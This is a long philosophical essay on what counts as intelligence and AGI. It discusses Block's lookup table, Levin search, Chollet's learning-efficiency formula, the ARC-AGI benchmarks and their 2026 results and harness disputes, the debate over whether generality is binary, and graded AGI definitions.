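| Person slowed a million times | 12 days for a one-second reply | An ordinary brain | Takes roughly twice as long to read and answer | Ordinary thought |
| Exhaustive search for a 100-bit program | Up to 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second | Little | Squares the number of candidates | Tries candidates one after another |
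| Lookup table for 1,000 characters | A few steps per character, if arranged as a tree | Up to 10¹⁴³¹ strings | Squares the number of strings | Finds a stored reply |

Speed cannot be what matters in all three cases. The table is the fastest of the three, if we ignore the time that signals would take to cross such a vast store, but it probably has the weakest claim to intelligence. The woman has the strongest claim even though she is extremely slow.

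How quickly running time grows with the length of the problem is a better way to distinguish the woman from the search. If both were a million times faster, she would be an ordinary person, but the search could handle programs only about 20 bits longer, a gain of less than three characters of text. For any particular problem, some speed-up would make the search fast enough, but it would be too slow again on a slightly longer one. The defender's scale therefore mixes two kinds of slowness. The woman is slower by a fixed multiple, which better hardware could remove, while the search falls further behind with every bit added to the problem.

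This also answers the objection that speed depends on hardware. How quickly the amount of computation a program needs grows with the size of the problem depends mostly on the program, so a new processor would not make an unintelligent program intelligent.

But growth has its own problems as a test. Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, and Block asked whether "avert" meant avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it. If postponing is enough, a smaller version of his table might qualify, one that used the 850 words of Basic English and fell back on stock phrases, as people do when they are bored. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify either, because our methods may also become hopeless on problems somewhat larger than those we usually meet.

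Shieber's calculation makes the first possibility doubtful for open-ended tests, where the judge may raise any subject. The second is more serious. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can efficiently solve the hardest puzzles whose answers are easy to check, such as very large Sudoku grids. If intelligence required solving every problem with polynomial resources, nobody would count as intelligent.

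A weaker requirement avoids this: as problems get larger, the computing resources a system needs should not grow much faster than those needed by other known methods for the same tasks. Trying every key is close to the best anyone can do against a good cipher, so failing to break one is not evidence against the intelligence of a person or a program. But brute-force search is far worse than a child at learning French. This requirement still needs a list of tasks, and resource use must be measured over a realistic range of problem sizes. Aaronson notes that human conversations have a limited length, and for any fixed limit a lookup table has a fixed size.

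How fast a system's computation grows with the size of a problem may only be a sign of something more basic, the way the system gets its answers. One of Aaronson's examples is the problem of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Some standard programs try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person who notices that there are more pigeons than holes sees at once that it can't be done, so their work grows only slowly as the numbers get larger.

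*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a reply to Aaronson, describes the lookup table as trading memory for computation. It argues that code that mostly "computes, rather than solves" is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

Efficiency would then be evidence of intelligence but not what intelligence consists of. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would do by calculating the path of every particle in their body. A longer conversation only means solving the same equations more times, so the amount of computation need not grow exponentially. Block thought this machine was arguably not intelligent, because it would be calculating paths and not thinking about the questions. Many people would disagree. Block made a similar claim about a computer that works from a theory of the person's psychology, but Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said this second claim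 went too far. If Block was right about the particle machine, though, no degree of efficiency is enough to make a machine intelligent.

The exhaustive search is harder to judge by its method than the table is. The table's replies came from its programmers, but a search finds its own answers, so Block can't dismiss it as an echo of someone else's intelligence. He can still object to how simple it is. He says his table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be equally elementary. Generating the next candidate and checking it against the data is not much more sophisticated.

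A defender could answer that the candidates are programs, and that a long enough search will eventually run one as capable as a person, if such a program exists. But the intelligence would then belong to that program, not to the search. The search runs it the same way as the many useless ones before it, and identifies it only by checking its output.

Premise 3 therefore holds for the slowed-down woman, who uses the same methods we do. It holds for the exhaustive search only if having an ability means eventually succeeding, however fast the required computation grows.

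## Whether intelligence is the ability to learn from little experience

A learner can waste experience as well as computing time. A person can learn a card game from a few hands, while some AI systems need millions. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being good at acquiring skills. A chess program may play well because its programmers wrote down what strong players know, or because it practised on millions of games. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to test AI systems against his definition, says that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill. The program's strength at chess then doesn't indicate how well it would handle a game that nobody had prepared it for.

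### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures knowledge by the length of programs. For each task, let H be the length of the shortest program that performs it to a required standard. The score depends on three quantities, all of them fractions of H:

- Priors, P, are the part of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- Experience, E, is the information about the program that the learner receives in training. Repeating a lesson that the learner remembers adds nothing, but repeating one that it has forgotten counts again.
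- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the part of the program that is missing both from the learner's initial state and from the shortest program that does best on the training examples.

If the training examples cover every case in the test, the shortest program that handles them may already be the answer, and GD is then 0. GD is high when a shortcut that works in training fails in the test. The formula is

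I = average over tasks of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required level of skill, w is a weight for how much the task matters, C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum covers every course that would bring the learner up to the required level. In words, a learner is intelligent if it gets far beyond what it knew and what it practised, relative to how much knowledge and practice it needed.

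Suppose two programs, A and B, each learn two card games and end up playing equally well. To keep the arithmetic simple, let w and θ be 1 and allow only one course of training per game. All the numbers are invented.

| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first game | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A, second game | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B, first game | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
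| B, second game | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A's average score is 0.55 and B's is 0.20, although B plays just as well. B scored lower in the first game because it kept forgetting what it had learned and needed about three times as much practice as A, and in the second because its designer had built in most of the strategy.

Block's conversation machine scores zero under the formula. Its programmers stored every reply in advance, so GD is 0.

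Averaging over tasks still requires a list of tasks. Chollet chooses tasks within the human range because he thinks researchers should aim for human-like intelligence and measure AI against people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition somewhat human-centred. The objection is correct, though Chollet does state his choice.

### Why brute force could score highly

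The formula doesn't measure how much computation a task takes. H is the length of the shortest program for the task, however long that program takes to run, and P, E and GD also ignore running time. By this measure, anyone who has seen an RSA cipher's public number has almost all the information needed to read the messages, even though finding the secret primes would take far too long.

Chollet's measure covers only efficiency in using information, though he lists efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives that might suit other purposes. Wang, by contrast, includes limited computing in his definition.

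The learner that uses Levin search looks for a program that reproduces its data. It starts with no knowledge of any particular subject, so P is small. It can store every example, so it never has to learn anything twice. If the shortest program that fits the examples is also the right one, this learner could have the same numbers as A in the table, and it would score 0.55 even if each game took 40,000 years of computing. People forget, so they might well score lower than it does.

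With few examples, the learner could still go wrong, because short programs in its programming language may not express the rule a person would think of. People have an advantage on puzzles designed by other people, since solver and designer rely on the same ideas about objects and movement. But a designer could add those ideas to the language as commands, though this would increase P. Requiring sample efficiency therefore doesn't by itself exclude brute force, and the history of Chollet's test supports this.

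### Puzzles with very few examples

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because H is incomputable. Along with the paper, Chollet released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules use only ideas such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

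*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through programs made from hand-written operations, and similar methods dominated for the next three years. That score is poor by human standards, but brute force was still the best method anyone had for puzzles that each came with only a handful of examples.

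Later systems did much better, and by July 2026 the best models solved more than 90% of both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. This is evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show that Google trained it to pass the test.

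ARC Prize accounts for computing mainly by publishing its cost. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, which ARC Prize calls "a key measure of efficiency". The public competitions also strictly limit computing. ARC-AGI-3 entrants must run their programs offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

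### ARC-AGI-3: learning by acting

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing changes until the player acts.

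ARC Prize also wanted the games to differ from one another. It considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. If people need h actions and the AI needs a, it scores

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last makes up a third of the total. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4% for the level anyway.

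The human figures come from 486 members of the public, whom ARC Prize paid to try candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline.

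*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The scoring penalises a system that searches by trying things out in the game. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest worked roughly this way, trying as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

However, only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, so the score leaves out computing, as Chollet's formula does. The ARC-AGI-3 paper accepts that an intelligent system should also save time and computing, but calls its reliance on a single count of actions "opinionated". The cost of a run appears separately, so a reader has to look at both figures to see whether a system is efficient.

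### The scores in 2026

No leading model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was released. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize was then comparing models with the second-best of the ten human players. It later switched to the median, and in the revised results of April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, while Gemini had 0.40%.

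Scores rose quickly after that. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

That software, called a harness, shows the model each new screen and passes its chosen move to the game. It also controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record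 when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It adds that many news reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

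### Which system the score describes

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old material. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

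Chollet replied that a harness is unacceptable if it was built for the test or contains knowledge of the test. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the tester reports both the settings and the cost.

This distinction is sensible and follows from his formula. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, which would count as priors under the formula. The Provider Adapter improves memory but contains no strategies for the games.

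Under the Standard harness, a model retains nothing after each move except what it has written down. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they kept their memories. The adapter therefore gives a fairer comparison with people in this respect, though the Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, but it now publishes both results.

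We therefore have to decide whether the memory features are part of "Astra" before we can say whether it learns as efficiently as a person. If they are, it clearly learns these games in fewer actions than a person. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. It found that this is still true of brute-force methods but not of the best models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

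Astra is more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in cost. The set ARC Prize used contains 55 games, so the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimates that electricity equal to what a tester's brain used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. The last comparison is very rough because it compares a price charged to customers with the cost of energy. A definition that mentions "efficiency" has to specify whether it means efficiency in actions or in cost.

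Astra doesn't appear to win by blind search. It wrote itself compact notes on objects, positions and rules, such as a line recording the turn and the player's coordinates and direction. In another test, where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Some of the tools it built in that test were search algorithms, which can try many routes without taking an action. This is another reason to measure computation as well as actions.

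### One kind of puzzle

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and so lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. This is a good reason, because "any skill" covers far more than 55 puzzle games. ARC Prize also says it warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

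ARC Prize's approach makes it hard to see what would count as proof of general intelligence. Each version of its test is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls "definitionally a moving target". When AI passes one version, the foundation therefore makes another. It is already considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

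The models may have become good at this kind of puzzle without becoming equally good at learning in general. The action count begins when the game does, so it leaves out all the earlier training. Chollet's formula would include that training, since P covers whatever a model knows at the start. Adults also bring decades of experience to the games, but they usually haven't practised on thousands of imitations.

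Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and there is some evidence that the model had specialised practice. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games but cannot prove it. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

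It is unclear which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that perception is not what holds leading models back, because Opus 4.6 could play well through the same interface once it had a hand-made strategy. This shows that the model could read the screen well enough to follow that strategy in that game, but it is weaker evidence about games where the model first has to notice what is important.

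### Whether learning efficiency is what "intelligence" means

Even a perfect test of learning efficiency would not show whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, one speaker doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that definitions based on performance and those based on acquiring skills measure different quantities. If so, better evidence about AI systems will not make the two kinds of definition agree.

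Chen notes that children seem to learn better than adults. If intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up, which is not how we normally use the word. Chollet could reply that children learn only some things faster, such as the sounds of a language, and that the comparison depends on which tasks are chosen. But his formula makes the problem worse in one way. An adult who learns Italian quickly because she already speaks Spanish gets less credit than someone who starts from nothing, although most people would admire how she used what she knew.

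Chen also claims that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing. The claim is wrong about data, since the formula gives lower scores to learners that need more of it, but right about computing, since the formula doesn't penalize learners for using more.

His objection about learning curves is harder to answer. Suppose one student quickly gets to 90% on a test and then slows down, while another starts slowly but is the first to reach 99%. Chollet's formula can rank them only after somebody sets θ, the required level of skill. The first student is the more efficient learner if θ is 80%, but the second is if θ is 99%.

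## Whether generality is a yes-or-no property

The level of skill that Chollet's formula requires, θ, is an arbitrary point on a continuous scale. Any threshold for AGI would be just as arbitrary if generality also came in degrees, but some writers think a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it.

### The case for a sharp line

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this case in a 2023 forum post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. On this view, a general intelligence can build a model of any new subject and use it to pursue its goals. Other minds can only apply methods they already have or learn by trial and error for a particular subject.

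Ruthenis supports the idea with two comparisons. A Turing-complete language can express every computable rule, but a language that falls even slightly short cannot, so some abilities are all-or-nothing. In probability theory, a few reasonable requirements leave essentially one correct way to revise beliefs, so some abilities may also exist in only one form. The comparisons show that such properties are possible, but not that intelligence is one of them.

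Ruthenis argues that human thought is Turing-complete. People can work through any mathematical object, using pen and paper if it is too big to hold in mind. They also compress what they know, treating a string of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. A market follows different rules from a trader, yet people learn the rules at every level from particle physics to politics. Ruthenis thinks any mind in a world larger than itself needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of concepts it will need.

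The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and limited only by speed and memory, which tools can extend. He argues that universality often arrives in a jump, when a small change made for some modest purpose lets a system handle every case of its kind. For example, Roman numerals have no standard letter above M, for 1,000, so larger numbers need new symbols or long rows of Ms, while ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. Deutsch expects AGI to come from a similar jump, starting from something much less powerful.

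His example also shows a weakness in the argument. Tally marks, which are far older than Roman numerals, can express every whole number too. Writing a million takes a million tally marks but only seven digits. Digits were therefore more efficient than tallies, but they didn't expand the set of numbers people could write.

### How little universality requires

In the comments on Ruthenis's post, a user called cfoster0 objects that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110 meets it with a row of black and white cells and an eight-entry table that determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With an unlimited row, this system can carry out any computation. If generality in minds is similar, there is a real threshold, but machines crossed it decades ago, and most of the progress since has come from finding better programs to run.

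A programming language that falls just short of Turing-completeness can also do almost everything people need in practice. Suppose that in some language the number of times a loop will run must be fixed before the loop starts. The language is not Turing-complete, because all its programs eventually stop. But it can express any calculation that takes at most 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, which includes almost everything anyone uses a computer for. Allowing loops that run until some condition is met would make the language Turing-complete, but the only computable rules this adds need far more than 2ⁿ steps on some inputs.

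Strictly speaking, no brain or physical computer is Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. Another commenter could see a yes-or-no difference only by imagining unlimited memory and, in effect, unlimited speed. This commenter saw a wide range of abilities among actual minds.

Ruthenis replies that general intelligence is a planning method that needs Turing-completeness to work with a model of any environment, but is not the same thing as Turing-completeness. It must also be able to use a new model without first practising in the environment. If you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, heard the rules again and had an hour to think before playing an opponent who moves at random, you would probably win easily. Ruthenis doubts that you would start by imagining random games. You would notice from the rules that the centre square is valuable, since it lies on four of the eight winning lines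 and a corner lies on only three. Ruthenis thinks an animal, by contrast, cannot form a concept first and work out a use for it later. When it tastes a new fruit, it learns at the same moment what the fruit is and whether to eat it.

This deals with Rule 110, which has no goals and makes no plans. cfoster0 next raises a harder case, AIXI, which plans with every program that fits its history. A computable version could start with short programs and small time limits, then gradually increase both program length and time. Its planner would accept models of any computable form, but the system would be useless. cfoster0 points out that adopting this kind of planning has not improved results nearly as much as other changes have.

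Ruthenis would not count such a program, because the post describes general intelligence as converging "quickly" on good methods, "without needing a lot of trial-and-error". That excludes brute-force search, but speed and the amount of trial and error both come in degrees. A definition that leaves them out gives a sharp threshold, and some very simple designs already meet it. If the definition includes them, someone has to decide how quickly a system must converge, and the comparison with Turing-completeness can't help with that decision.

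Ruthenis has another reason for thinking that machines have not yet crossed the line. If a simple algorithm could efficiently solve a wide range of problems, programmers would have discovered it last century and would now use it for everything from calculators to image recognition. Ruthenis concludes that general intelligence must need a large store of concepts to work on. cfoster0 agrees that a general planner achieves little without knowledge, but disagrees that anyone still has to invent the planner. The general algorithms, cfoster0 suggests, may be simple, old and inefficient, and the knowledge they work on may account for most of the difference between a weak mind and a strong one.

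### Gradual causes and sudden effects

Another commenter accepts that universality is binary but expects the traits behind it, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, to grow fairly steadily. A system would become universal when those traits passed some level, without any jump in what it could do. Ruthenis expects a larger change, because a mind that can use its own new concepts can build further concepts on them without waiting for experiments or more training. The commenter replies that AI already creates similar feedback by helping researchers build better AI, and sees no clear reason to expect the new kind to be much more powerful.

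A different commenter suggests a mathematical model for this. Suppose each idea leads on average to r further ideas, each of those leads to r more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total that grows from a single idea is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, 10 when r is 0.9, and infinite when r reaches 1. A steady improvement in r therefore crosses an exact line between finite and infinite totals, which differ in kind.

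But the line is exact only for a process that never ends. With a fixed number of rounds, the total changes smoothly as r passes 1:

| r | Total after 100 rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds | Total with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million | infinite |

After 100 rounds, the totals would show no sign that r = 1 is special. After 1,000 rounds, a difference of 0.02 in r makes the totals differ by a factor of about 21,000. There may therefore be a sharp line that matters greatly in the long run, even though systems just above and just below it perform similarly for a long time.

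Actual minds also differ in memory, speed and accumulated knowledge. The commenter who doubted the relevance of unlimited memory points out that early language, writing and the concept of a Turing machine each let people handle problems they could not handle before. It seems to the commenter that any line drawn through this history would exclude humans or include most animals and language models. Ruthenis accepts that minds vary but thinks they can all contain the same general ability, while differing in how much computing power it has, how often they use it, whether instinct overrides it and how well they direct it.

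### Humans, chimpanzees and weaker general minds

The best evidence that generality needs explaining comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have no instinct for either, but they can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. They have also learned to prove theorems and land probes on Mars, although they did not evolve to do either.

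"General intelligence" can be a name for whatever makes human intelligence apply far more widely than a chimpanzee's, even before anyone has a theory of how it works. This definition doesn't require perfect generality, which humans lack. People learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, even though walking is the harder problem for a machine. The term also doesn't refer to what intelligence tests measure, since those compare people with one another.

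Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, but a general intelligence may not have to perform at about the human level. Besides whatever makes them general, people inherited specialised abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A mind without these could be weaker than ours overall and still learn a far wider range of subjects than a chimpanzee can. It might not resemble an impaired human, or any creature we know. A machine could also be more general than people. If it could rewrite its own code, for example, it might give itself specialised machinery for programming, whereas people have to program with brains that evolved for other purposes.

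A general intelligence below human level is therefore conceivable. For example, a program might learn chess, bookkeeping and Welsh in a few weeks each but never get past beginner level in any of them. Such a program could reasonably be called "crude AGI". A brute-force learner would not qualify, because on any real computer it would make no progress in Welsh and would do worse than a chimpanzee at most things that chimpanzees learn.

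It is less clear that the gap between humans and other animals comes from a single yes-or-no property. cfoster0 thinks that humans and other animals have much the same learning abilities, and that language let humans pass on and accumulate what they learned. Another commenter attributes much of the gap to human hands, which made intelligence more useful by making tools possible. Ruthenis replies that culture depends on the general ability, since an abstract idea is useless to anyone who can't plan with it. Another objection in the comments is that if no special mental ability were needed, many more species should have developed something like early human culture.

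Both sides explain part of the evidence. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A child born 50,000 years ago could probably have learned algebra at a modern school, so accumulated knowledge explains most of the difference between those people and us. It doesn't explain why chimpanzees raised among people learn some signs but never algebra. That must be due to some inherited difference, though it could be a large difference of degree. All the species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct, so nobody can test whether their abilities rose steadily or in a jump.

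### Where a crude AGI would fit

The meaning of "crude AGI" depends on whether there is a line between general systems and others, and where it is. If the line is sharp and low, a very weak system can be fully general, and the program in our original argument may well be an AGI. But we would then learn little from the label, because it would also apply to many other simple programs.

If a sharp line separates AGI from other systems, and any system that crosses it immediately has great ability, then there is no crude AGI. A universal learner that achieves nothing is then no more an AGI than a calculator is. If there is no line, "crude AGI" refers to part of a scale, as "small town" does, and people can reasonably disagree about where that part begins. Graded definitions of AGI take this approach.

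On Deutsch's view, a mind can be slow but cannot be partly general. He would also deny that a program that only predicts is generally intelligent, because he thinks general intelligence consists in creating explanations.

Ruthenis sets a high threshold for general intelligence but allows for a "weak" AGI just above it. In a weak AGI, the general ability would exist but have few resources, and instinct or habit would decide nearly everything. The model is early humans, who lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. From the outside, a weak AGI would be almost impossible to tell from a system with no general ability. Ruthenis thinks this stage might be very short or not happen, because developers already train AI systems with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need.

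A weak AGI of this kind would improve rapidly if its general ability had more computing power or more control over what the system did. Levin search would not, since extra computing power barely helps it. Someone could therefore accept that an AGI can be weak and still deny that a brute-force learner is one.

### What would count as evidence

Ruthenis says that if general intelligence did not exist, each species would have its own special ways of thinking, and some would be closed to us. Octopuses, for instance, would often carry out plans that worked for reasons nobody could discover, and much of nature would remain beyond our understanding. Since we see nothing like this, Ruthenis concludes that people are fully general. cfoster0 replies that nature did baffle people at first, and that they came to understand it through centuries of accumulated work. Another commenter asks how we would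 know if there were things we could not understand. We would at least notice an octopus that kept succeeding inexplicably, but biologists would probably treat it as an unsolved problem rather than proof of a limit on human thought.

A more practical test is to train an AI on everything except one field, such as complexity theory, then give it the problems that led people to invent that field. Or its training data could stop at a certain date, and it would have to make later discoveries itself. Ruthenis thinks the right size for the gap in the AI's knowledge is hard to choose. An AI might fill a small gap by combining ideas it already had, since it knows more subjects than any one person. Most people couldn't fill a large gap either.

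Ruthenis's preferred solution is to lead the AI through a long series of small discoveries in an obscure branch of mathematics. Each discovery would depend on concepts the AI had formed earlier, but none would require genius. If generality is binary, some systems should stall after a few steps, however capable they are at familiar work, while others keep going. If it comes in degrees, the number of steps systems complete should grow steadily as they improve. This test was still only a proposal in 2023.

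A sudden rise in test scores would be much weaker evidence, because gradual improvement can produce one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring has a similar effect, since a fourfold gain in efficiency can raise the score sixteenfold. The best models' rapid rise on that test in 2026 therefore doesn't show that they crossed a threshold.

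Success by a language model is also hard to interpret. In Ruthenis's example, a model is told that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and is asked to add 3. The model answers 2, but it may only have put a new name into a pattern it already had for variables. Ruthenis suspected in 2023 that language models did everything this way, with patterns that ranged from arithmetic to philosophy, and put the chance that GPT-4 was a weak AGI below 2%. Since then, models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, so it is harder to argue that they only fill in known patterns. A defender of the theory can still say that the games resemble ones the models have seen. Ruthenis admits that we may not be able to tell a weak AGI from a very large stock of ready-made methods by behaviour alone.

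Better evidence might come from inside the systems. Ruthenis's theory would gain support if researchers found a single mechanism that a network used for every kind of unfamiliar problem, and that made the network much more capable once it had fully formed in training. Finding different mechanisms for different kinds of problem would favour cfoster0's side. cfoster0 argues that engineers have already managed planning, strategic games and language understanding without a general core, though people once thought each of them required one.

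## How different definitions of AGI classify the same systems

Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. A definition of AGI combines several separate choices:

- which tasks count
- whose performance the system has to match
- what share of the tasks it has to pass
- how much time, money and computing it may use
- whether testers score the skills it has or how well it learns new ones

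Even a change of wording can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job too, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how the experts pictured "tasks" and "labour" more than what they expected of machines.

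### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform or how much they may cost to run. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can also change what counts by lowering prices. If it made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of economically valuable work, and mastering it would count for less. Some forecasters avoid this by using a fixed list of jobs, and ask when AI could do more than 90% of those that existed in 2025.

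At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single line with a grid. One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side has five levels of performance above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
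- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least at the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the skill, so a Competent system has to write English as well as the median fluent writer. Morris and colleagues class the protein program AlphaFold as a Superhuman narrow system. They classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as an Emerging AGI, although they thought it was already Competent at short essays and simple programs. They consider Competent AGI the closest match to most older definitions, and Exceptional AGI the match for the definition in OpenAI's charter.

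Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, also uses a simpler scale. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He had given nearly the same definition earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In his proposed test, a system would first have to pass every typical human cognitive task. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding a weak point.

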